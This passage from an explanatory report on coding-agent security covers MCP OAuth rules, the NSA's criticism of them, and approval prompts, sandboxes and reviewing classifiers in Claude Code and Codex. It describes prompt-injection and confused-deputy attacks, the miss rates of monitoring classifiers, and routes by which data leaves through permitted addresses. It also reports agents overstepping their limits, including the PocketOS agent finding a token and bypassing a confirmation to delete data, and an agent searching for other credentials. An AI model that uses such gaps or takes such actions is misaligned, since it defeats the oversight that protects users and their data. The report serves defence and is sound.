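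## The protocol's rules for credentials, and the NSA's criticism

Any program that found the token in the PocketOS case could use it. MCP's rules for remote servers are meant to produce a safer, short-lived token that a user has approved for one server and a few kinds of action. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises defence organisations on computer security, criticised the protocol's rules as too weak. The maintainers released a large revision on 28 July, but it was probably not a reply to the NSA, because they had settled its contents by 21 May.

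### Signing in to a remote server

MCP uses OAuth for sign-in, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. Suppose a developer connects a coding agent to the company's issue tracker through a remote MCP server. The client, which runs inside the host, requests access to the MCP server's tools for reading and changing tickets. An authorisation server, often the company's existing login service, checks who the developer is and issues the tokens that give the client access.

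Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorisation server. It should also name the scopes the request needs.
2. The client reads that document and fetches the authorisation server's own details, including the addresses for the next steps.
3. The client identifies itself and opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server. It sends along the scopes it wants, the name of the MCP server and a hash of a random secret.
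4. The developer signs in and approves the request.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client exchanges the code and the random secret for an access token. Anyone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret, a safeguard known as PKCE.
7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it every time.

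In the first step, the issue tracker's server might name a single scope, `tickets:read`. If the agent later tries to close a ticket, the server refuses and names the extra scope, which the developer has to approve in the browser. Because each such request interrupts the developer, the maintainers let servers request related scopes together. This reduces interruptions but gives the agent some permissions before it needs them.

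The server's author largely determines how narrow the token is. If the server names no scopes in its refusal, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes a particular service requires. Clients should also keep their existing scopes when they request new ones, so permissions accumulate, as they can with GitHub's OAuth logins.

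Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. The authorisation server can confirm that the developer approved closing tickets, but not that the developer wants this particular ticket closed.

### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose the company's login service also issues tokens for a payroll server. If the payroll server accepted any valid token from that service, someone who took over the issue tracker's server could collect developers' tokens there and use them on the payroll server.

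MCP's rules close this route by tying each token to one server. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and an MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that this binding works only if the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send the MCP server's name even if the authorisation server ignores it.

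A related rule forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token that the client sent to another API. The issue tracker's MCP server usually has to call the tracker's own API, and it must obtain a separate token to do so. Forwarding the client's token would be easier, but the API's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong program, and limits that the API applies to particular callers may stop working. An attacker with a stolen token could also use the MCP server as a relay.

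The developer notices little of this, since the extra work falls on the server's operator, who has to register with the API's login service and manage a second set of tokens. Holding those tokens makes the server a more attractive target.

### How a proxy becomes a confused deputy

Many MCP servers are thin proxies for a service that has its own OAuth login. A proxy often registers with that service once and uses the same identity for every client, so the service cannot distinguish between clients.

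Suppose a developer approves the proxy while connecting a legitimate agent, and the service stores the approval. An attacker who has registered their own client with the proxy may then be able to start a sign-in for that client in the developer's browser. Because the service already has an approval for the proxy, it lets the sign-in continue without asking the developer again, which can give the attacker access to the developer's account. The proxy is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, and the attack doesn't depend on misleading a language model.

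The proxy can fix this by requesting consent separately for each client before it contacts the service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the result. A developer who uses three agents with the same proxy has to approve three times instead of once, which is a small inconvenience. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports account-takeover flaws in remote servers run by several well-known organisations and attributes them to the proxy design.

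### From no sign-in to the July 2026 revision

| Version of the standard | Main change to credentials |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate authorisation servers issue tokens, each for one MCP server |
| 25 November 2025 | Metadata documents become the preferred way for clients to identify themselves; clients can request scopes gradually |
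| 28 July 2026 | Clients check who issued a response and keep credentials tied to their issuer; self-registration is on its way out |

The first version reflected MCP's origins as a way to connect tools on one machine. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) note in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that developers still often neglected authentication after the standard supported it. The June 2025 change helped because, as Parecki (2025) summarised it, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, so the developer of a small server could leave the hardest part to an existing login service.

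The 2026 revision changes how clients identify themselves. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, a client registers itself and supplies a callback address, where the browser sends the one-time code after the user approves access. Many authorisation servers let anyone register any address, so an attacker's client could receive a code if a user approved it by mistake. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* reports confirming this weakness in 114 of the 119 servers that could be tested, out of 2,428 with OAuth. All 119 allowed self-registration, so the share among MCP servers in general is probably lower.

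With a client metadata document, the client's identifier is a web address. The authorisation server fetches a short file from that address listing the client's name and permitted callback addresses, as in the example from Model Context Protocol (2026). An attacker can't edit a file on another company's website, but a malicious local program could still pose as a well-known agent because the file doesn't show which program on the user's machine receives the authorisation code. Authorisation servers should show an extra warning in such cases, though it helps only if users read it.

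The issuer check guards against malicious authorisation servers. A client may use dozens of authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over an authorisation code from an honest one. Before opening the browser, the client must now record which server it expects, then compare that with any identifier in the response. Model Context Protocol also requires clients to store credentials under the issuer's name and never present them to a different issuer. Users don't have to do anything for either rule. The issuer check still has a gap because honest authorisation servers do not yet have to include their identifier. The maintainers expect to make this compulsory later.

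Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. That is reassuring, because years of use elsewhere have exposed many of the mistakes developers make with them.

### Servers that remember nothing, and questions in the middle of a call

The July revision also made MCP stateless, meaning that each request carries all the protocol information a server needs to process it. Large services can then send a request to any of their machines. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as a half-finished order, gives the model a string, called a handle, that the model passes back in later calls.

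A handle is in the model's context, so planted text might persuade the model to reveal it or to use someone else's. *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity, and recommends tying each handle to the user's verified account. If a server does both, a stolen handle is useless to anyone signed in as a different user. But these rules don't prevent planted text from getting the user's own agent to misuse a handle.

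Servers can still ask the user a question, but only while handling a call. In the example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server responds to a deletion request with the question "Delete 3 files?". The client collects the user's answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

In the maintainers' Model Context Protocol release post, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the change. Supabase's MCP server already worked without sessions, which had made it hard to ask users questions. It could now ask them to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

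A server is often better placed than the host to determine when an action needs the developer's approval. The host may see only a database query, while the server can detect that the query affects live customer records. The server could let an agent delete test data freely and require approval only for changes to production data, which would spare the developer most of the interruptions.

The confirmation has two weaknesses. The server receives the answer from the client and cannot verify that a person gave it, so a host can answer automatically without asking the user. An agent can also bypass the confirmation by calling the service's API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

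### What the NSA criticised

In its guidance *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026), the NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, which also spread before their designers had worked out how to secure them. The agency accepts that MCP is useful but objects that its safety depends on each developer's discipline instead of on guarantees in the protocol.

The first criticism is that authentication is optional and many developers leave it out. Of the 7,973 live remote servers found in the measurement study, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. It was reachable from the internet without a login and exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

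A server that publishes a library's documentation does not need a login, and requiring one would inconvenience its users, so there is some reason for the standard to keep authentication optional. But the protocol has no way to identify servers that hold private data, so developers who forget to turn on authentication get no reminder.

The NSA also objects that MCP has no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, such as a role that may read records but not delete them. A company that already assigns roles to its staff has to translate them into the scopes of each server. If it has 6 roles and 30 servers, that means

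6 × 30 = 180 sets of permissions

to define and keep up to date. Many companies will be tempted to grant everyone the same broad access.

Three further criticisms concern what happens after the sign-in:

- **Tokens.** The NSA found no binding rules on how long tokens last, how to revoke them or how to prevent their reuse. A stolen token could therefore remain useful for a long time.
- **Silent changes.** A server that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without a fresh approval.
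- **Logs.** The standard leaves audit records to developers, and many keep few or none. An investigator may then be unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

The guidance is less convincing on how often these weaknesses cause harm. Its list of "real-world MCP security issues" includes the GitHub and WhatsApp leaks, which researchers staged. Its account of the GitHub server also omits the fine-grained tokens that can limit an agent to one repository.

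### What the NSA recommends

Several of the NSA's recommendations add little work for developers. It advises organisations to choose maintained servers, keep an inventory of them, install security fixes and scan their own networks for servers that lack authentication. A regular scan might have found the open customer database, and it requires no work from the people who use agents.

Other recommendations restrict the agent more. The NSA wants companies to keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, run servers for private data locally, confine each tool with the operating system's controls, and filter outgoing connections. Keeping the tools apart would break up the lethal trifecta but also rule out jobs that need both kinds of data.

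The NSA also recommends logging every tool call with its inputs and the identity behind it. Such a log would have shown which calls followed the planted issue in the Pacman repository. It would also contain another copy of private data, so the company would have to protect the log as carefully as the original records.

The hardest recommendation to follow is to sign individual messages and give them expiry times. MCP has no standard way to do this, so the client and the server would both need the same custom addition. A company can make that addition to its own clients and servers, but it would lose the ability to connect any agent to any server, which is the main reason to use MCP.

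For the wider risks of agents, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint government guidance that Australia's cyber security centre published in April 2026.

### Which criticisms the July revision answers

| The NSA's criticism | Rules since July 2026 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication is optional | Still optional | No |
| No role-based permissions | Still no roles; each server defines its own scopes | No |
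| Weak rules on token lifetimes | Secure storage is compulsory; short-lived access tokens are a recommendation | Partly |
| Attackers can hijack sessions | The protocol has no sessions; servers with authorisation must verify every request | Largely |
| Servers change silently | Clients can subscribe to notices of changes, but nobody has to approve them | No |
| Poor audit logs | Standard identifiers for tracing a call; no compulsory audit log | Partly |

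The NSA seems to have overstated the problem with tokens. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without another sign-in. MCP's rules require authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's laptop. The maintainers' list of July changes doesn't mention this rule, so it probably existed when the NSA wrote that the core specification required nothing. The NSA is still right that the standard sets no maximum lifetime for an access token. A short lifetime would barely inconvenience users, because the client can renew the token in the background.

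The tracing identifiers are a useful step towards better logs. A company can use them to follow one tool call from the host through the MCP server to whatever the server contacts next, but only if each program along the way records the identifiers.

*MCP’s Auth Hardening*, an assessment by the security vendor Tigera, likewise concludes that the revision improves how clients sign in but does not cover the agent's own identity, decisions about individual requests, delegation or audit. For example, a token can show that a developer approved an application, but not which of the developer's five running agents made a call.

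### Who has to enforce the rules

The NSA quotes the maintainers' statement that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. That is true of rules about what happens inside one program. An MCP server can't check whether a host showed its user an approval dialog, and a host can't check whether a server keeps proper logs.

This is less true of rules about what one program sends to another. A server can refuse a token meant for a different server, and a client can reject a response from the wrong issuer. The maintainers can also test for such behaviour. Since July, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the project's test suite covers it, and the maintainers score official development kits against the same tests. They could therefore turn several of the standard's recommendations into requirements, including the one for the identifier that the issuer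 check relies on.

Kale (2026), a developer of agent systems, argues in the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision moves security duties in the wrong direction for unprepared companies. The piece does not report an attack. Kale says that without sessions, companies have to inspect every request, and that a handle in the conversation works as a credential for anyone who can read or insert it.

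Kale is right that the model can now see handles, whereas it could not see the old session identifiers. But the headline claim holds only for servers that break the rule against treating a handle as proof of identity. Kale's argument also undervalues a benefit to companies. Every request to a remote server now includes its method and the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block calls to `delete_ticket` without reading the rest of the message. Servers reject requests whose header does not match the message.

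Developers do have more to get right, though. If they move an old server to the new version without tying its handles to users, they could introduce a flaw. A rule that every server author has to implement will fail more often than one that a shared development kit implements for them.

### Leaked credentials in the official Python kit

Shared kits can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses them. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official kit for building MCP software in Python. Affected versions did not always check the sign-in address that an MCP server gave a client, so a malicious server could direct the client's credentials to the attacker.

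The client sent its long-lived secret, the one-time code, and the random secret that normally makes a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, showed in a test that an attacker could exchange all three for a valid token with all the permissions the user had granted. The user saw the genuine sign-in page, so even a careful person would have had no reason to refuse.

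MCP's July specification anticipated this kind of mistake, warning that the issuer check gives no protection if the client learned the expected issuer from an unvalidated source. All four main development kits, including the Python one, supported the revision on the day of its release, but the Python kit's maintainers didn't release the missing checks until 7 September, almost six weeks later.

| Version line | Affected | Fixed in |
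|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw is most serious for automated agents that sign in without a person, for which the maintainers rated it 7.5 out of 10. Upgrading doesn't protect those agents unless the developer also states in the code which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 gives only a type of warning that Python hides by default, so an agent's owner could easily install the fix and remain exposed. Anyone who may have connected to an untrusted server should also replace the client secret and revoke its tokens.

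The flaw did not affect local servers or clients that attach their own tokens. In the remaining cases, narrow scopes would have limited the damage, because the attacker could get only the permissions the application already had.

### Where servers keep their secrets

MCP's OAuth rules cover only remote servers. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, usually from a variable that the host sets when it starts the server. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, often with the values stored in the host's configuration file. Many of these credentials are long-lived API keys, partly because some services don't support OAuth.

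*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the largest survey of how MCP servers handle credentials, covering more than 5,200 open-source servers. In the survey, 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix, the company behind the survey, also reports that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables. Astrix sells protection for such credentials and released a tool to address the problem along with the results.

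The 8.5% figure is less worrying than it looks because local servers that avoid OAuth are following the standard, and the survey examined published code, much of which developers presumably run on their own machines. Of the 7,973 live remote servers in the measurement study, 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. *Exposed by Design* found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 internet-facing servers it tested in July 2026. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

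Secrets written directly into a server's published code are much rarer. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a scan of 14,353 servers that flagged 99, or 0.69%. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.26%, or about 37 servers. A few of the credentials appeared to be live, and the researchers reported them before publishing.

A coding agent's shell can often read a key even when it is stored outside the published code, as Goel's experiment showed. A local server can therefore follow all of MCP's rules and still leave a permanent key where the agent can read it.

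A remote server with OAuth keeps the service's own key off the laptop and replaces it with a token that can expire within an hour. But the developer has to sign in through a browser and trust the server's operator with the data. If a service offers only a permanent key, the developer can create a separate one for the agent with as few permissions as the service allows, and replace it every few months.

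## Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

The host can limit an agent by requiring approval before an action or by running commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer both controls but rely on them to different degrees.

### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code used to ask the user before editing a file or running most commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and made it the default for most subscribers in August. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person opens a session in a terminal or Visual Studio Code.

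Codex still asks the user for approval by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. But it needs approval for fewer actions because it runs commands in a sandbox from the start. The table shows the defaults on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky actions | A second model | The user; a second model is optional |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
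| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Approved addresses only; the list starts empty | None without approval |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox | Not covered by the sandbox's rules |
| Mode that removes nearly all checks | `bypassPermissions` | Full access |

A new Claude Code user therefore depends mainly on a model's judgement, while a new Codex user depends mainly on limits that the operating system enforces.

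Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several other modes for Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent can read files but must ask before doing almost anything else. Another mode also allows edits in the project folder, and plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. For automated jobs, `dontAsk` refuses anything the user has not approved in advance. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

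Codex has fewer choices. It can ask the user, use Auto-review, in which a second model answers the approval requests, or run with Full access. OpenAI points out that changing the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that version 0.149.0 retired a stricter policy, which asked before running any command Codex did not know to be safe. Both companies are moving away from asking a person about each command.

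Users can add their own rules for particular commands. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode. The reviewing model also treats an instruction in the conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked", as a reason to block a deployment, much as Jason Lemkin wanted his code freeze to work. But an instruction is weaker than a rule, because the model finds it by rereading the conversation, and the host may drop it when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a rule instead for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

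### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither post reports how many prompts its figure covers.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97 in 100 concerned harmless commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

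The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. The decline is the best evidence that the number of prompts is itself a problem, and that adding more could make an agent less safe.

The 13.6% figure may understate how often developers at work would catch dangerous commands. The testers used a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. But even if working developers caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

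People do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the whole job. A permission prompt interrupts the work and may show a long command that the user would have to decipher. At 15 seconds each, reading 100 prompts a day properly would take

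100 × 15 ÷ 60 = 25 minutes,

and the agent would stand idle each time until the user answered.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A strict default can therefore protect people less than a milder one that they would have kept.

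### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

With a sandbox, the host can let a command run without asking, because the operating system will stop the command if it tries to leave the permitted area. The user sees a prompt only when the agent wants to go further, for example to contact a new website. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced this feature for Claude Code in October 2025. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who previously saw 100 prompts would see

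100 × (1 − 0.84) = 16.

Anthropic did not publish the number of developers or sessions behind that figure, and its own engineers may work differently from its customers. The figure also measures only convenience. Nobody tested whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, although the experiment with paid testers gives some reason to expect that they do.

OpenAI's figures suggest a similar effect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 needed a decision.

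The main drawback of sandboxing for developers is that some tools stop working. According to Anthropic, many database drivers and plain `ssh`, a program for logging in to other computers, cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an address the user has allowed. The user can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. Claude Code can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can disable this option, but some tasks will then fail.

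The user also has to check that the sandbox is running. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox unless the user runs it inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start on a supported system, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Codex version 0.150.0 is safer because it blocks commands on Linux and Windows if its sandbox fails. Anthropic offers the stricter behaviour as a setting, which any company that relies on the sandbox should turn on.

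### A second model as the reviewer

In auto mode, Claude Code normally sends shell commands, web requests and MCP calls to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Claude Code can read files and edit most files in the project without this review, since the user can undo an edit through version control.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through a larger share of dangerous actions.

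The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. Planted text in a bug report therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve a bad action. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. However, without the tool results, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up a server's name or made it up.

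When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. A mistaken block is therefore much less disruptive than a prompt, since the agent can often continue without anyone noticing. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier is also meant to catch accidents that involve no attacker. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching files and environment variables for other tokens. The PocketOS deletion started in much the same way. Auto mode should block such a search, because the user may have created those tokens for a different purpose.

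### What happens to 1,000 actions

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

- **Ordinary work.** The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using.
- **Real overreach.** It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.
- **Simulated data theft.** It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

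Suppose that the classifier reviews 1,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. That share is an assumption, and the true one is probably much lower in most sessions. There are then 990 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones:

990 × 0.004 ≈ 4 harmless actions stopped,

10 × 0.17 = 1.7 harmful actions allowed.

The classifier would stop about 12 actions, four of them wrongly. The next table shows the same calculation for other shares of harmful actions.

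| Assumed harmful share | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions allowed, if all are overreach | Harmful actions allowed, if all are data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

With no review, all 10 harmful actions in the 1% case would go ahead. A person who caught 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, would miss 8.6 of the 10. The classifier is better than either, but one or two harmful actions per 1,000 actions is still too many if one could delete a production database.

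The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

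### Later tests of automatic review

Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and the classifier now normally runs on a newer model. In the August study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the vendor had shown the paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. Across Apollo's tests, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

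Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the sessions. Anthropic found that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests, but keen users may have been both more productive and quicker to adopt auto mode.

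Codex's Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox and certain calls to connected apps and MCP servers. In OpenAI's sample, it approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 stops that manual approval would have required.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but 90.2% when the test also included attacks with other goals, such as deleting files. OpenAI considers many of the additional missed attacks too minor to block. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company built its own tests.

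Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each one ten times with MCP tools that control a web browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full access.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the models. Only 0.09% of the attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost none left for auto mode to stop. Auto-review had a larger effect, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds. The test excluded both companies' browser extensions and their built-in protections, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

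Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is more reasonable than asking them to review everything, because a developer who approves two production changes a day can read both properly.

### What a sandbox stops

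In a sandbox, the operating system applies the same limits to every command and any program it starts, without having to judge whether the command is dangerous. The limits therefore hold even if planted text has completely misled the model. For example, a command that tries to change a file in another project fails.

A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a misled agent could send out the developer's login keys. An agent with unrestricted file access could get around those limits by changing a program that runs outside the sandbox and using it to reach the network. For the same reason, both products protect their own configuration. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from editing the project's list of MCP servers, and Codex makes its settings folder in the project read-only. These protections would prevent a sandboxed command from adding a malicious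 server to the project for later sessions.

A sandbox would have helped less reliably at PocketOS. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, so the agent could still have found the token. It would then have needed network access to Railway, and a developer might have refused an unexpected request for that during a staging task. But a company that hosts its product on Railway could easily have allowed the address months earlier.

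Anthropic lets users hide particular credentials from sandboxed commands. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token only in requests to addresses the user has permitted. The agent can then use the token but cannot copy it. However, the user has to list each credential and let the proxy decrypt the traffic. Hiding credentials this way protects against theft more than misuse, since a request to delete a volume at Railway would still have carried a valid token if the user had permitted Railway's address.

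Claude Code's cloud version also limits how the agent uses the credential. The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and a proxy checks each request to GitHub before adding the token. For example, the proxy can refuse to push code to any branch except the one set for the session. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline by default. This is safer, but the agent then can't do work that needs a live service.

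### How data leaves through a permitted address

A network limit controls which sites an agent can reach but not what data it sends to them. If a developer allows `github.com` so that the agent can fetch code, it can also send code there, including to someone else's repository. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the domain name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let private data leak.

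OpenAI's *Permissions* likewise cautions that its network rules do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its protections because of failures along permitted network routes.

A shorter list of allowed addresses reduces this risk but causes more interruptions. OpenAI describes a compromise for its own staff, in which Codex can reach expected addresses, cannot reach certain blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can name the addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. Approval lasts only for that command, so the addresses do not stay open for the rest of the session.

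A sandbox can't protect the files the agent is supposed to change. If the agent follows planted instructions and adds harmful code to the project, the sandbox permits the edit. The code may later run outside the sandbox, on a colleague's laptop or in production. Developers still have to review the finished changes as they would a colleague's.

### MCP servers outside the sandbox

Neither product's command sandbox confines local MCP servers. In Claude Code, they run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on, so the fake crypto-trading tools could have read a user's files. OpenAI states that its permission profiles cover local commands, while MCP servers "use their own controls". It is less specific about what a local server can reach, but Codex users can't rely on the command sandbox to contain one.

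The user can also confine local servers by running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which is still in beta. Anthropic advises this for fully unattended work because the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The user has to specify which folders the agent may change and which addresses it needs, including the model's. A developer who distrusts only one local server can instead run that server in the sandbox program, which takes less setup.

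Remote MCP servers run outside the sandbox and act with their own tokens. Switching off network access for shell commands doesn't disconnect these servers, because the host makes the connection. The agent could still publish private code through a connected GitHub server if that server's token and the approval settings allowed it.

Approval is therefore the host's main control over a remote server, but it has gaps. Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool marked as destructive, but the server's author decides whether to mark it. Claude Code's classifier reviews MCP calls and has a rule against moving content from a private repository to a public place, which is what happened in the Pacman demonstration. But it does not receive the tools' output, so it must infer from the agent's actions where the content came from. If the agent writes a script that calls several MCP tools, the classifier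 reviews the script once rather than checking each call. Only a narrowly scoped token firmly limits what a remote server can do.

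## Designs that keep untrusted text away from sensitive actions

Approval prompts, reviewing models and scanners are meant to catch anything harmful before it takes effect, but they all miss some of it. Other designs limit what the model can do when planted text fools it. The simplest is a rule a developer can apply in a few minutes, and the most elaborate track the source of every piece of data. Several of these designs stop nearly all the attacks in published tests, but the agent often completes fewer tasks.

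### At most two of three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent may have any two of these without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third capability because it includes changes as well as messages. The rule therefore also covers an attacker who wants to delete a database rather than copy it.

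An agent that reads public issues, sees private code and can publish, like the one in the Pacman demonstration, has all three properties. Its owner can comply with the rule by removing any one of them.

| Property removed | How the agent then works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | It reads only issues that maintainers wrote or approved | Outsiders' reports wait for a maintainer |
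| B, private data | It works only in the public repository | It cannot fix faults in private code |
| C, unsupervised changes | It reads the issue and the code and drafts a fix; a person approves anything it publishes | Someone has to review each draft |

Removing C (the ability to change state or communicate externally) is usually the easiest choice for a coding agent, because most teams review code before merging it anyway. For a fast-moving internal coding agent with access to production, Meta suggests removing A (exposure to untrusted input) by filtering everything the agent reads according to its author. GitHub's lockdown mode does much the same. Removing B (access to sensitive systems or private data) is less safe than it looks if the agent works on a public project that many people install. The project is then arguably a sensitive system itself, since an attacker could use the agent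 to add harmful code to it.

An agent can also swap properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. An agent fixing the invoice bug could read the customer's public report, lose its network access, and then open the private `billing-api` repository. This is more flexible than the one-repository rule, although the agent still couldn't publish the fix itself.

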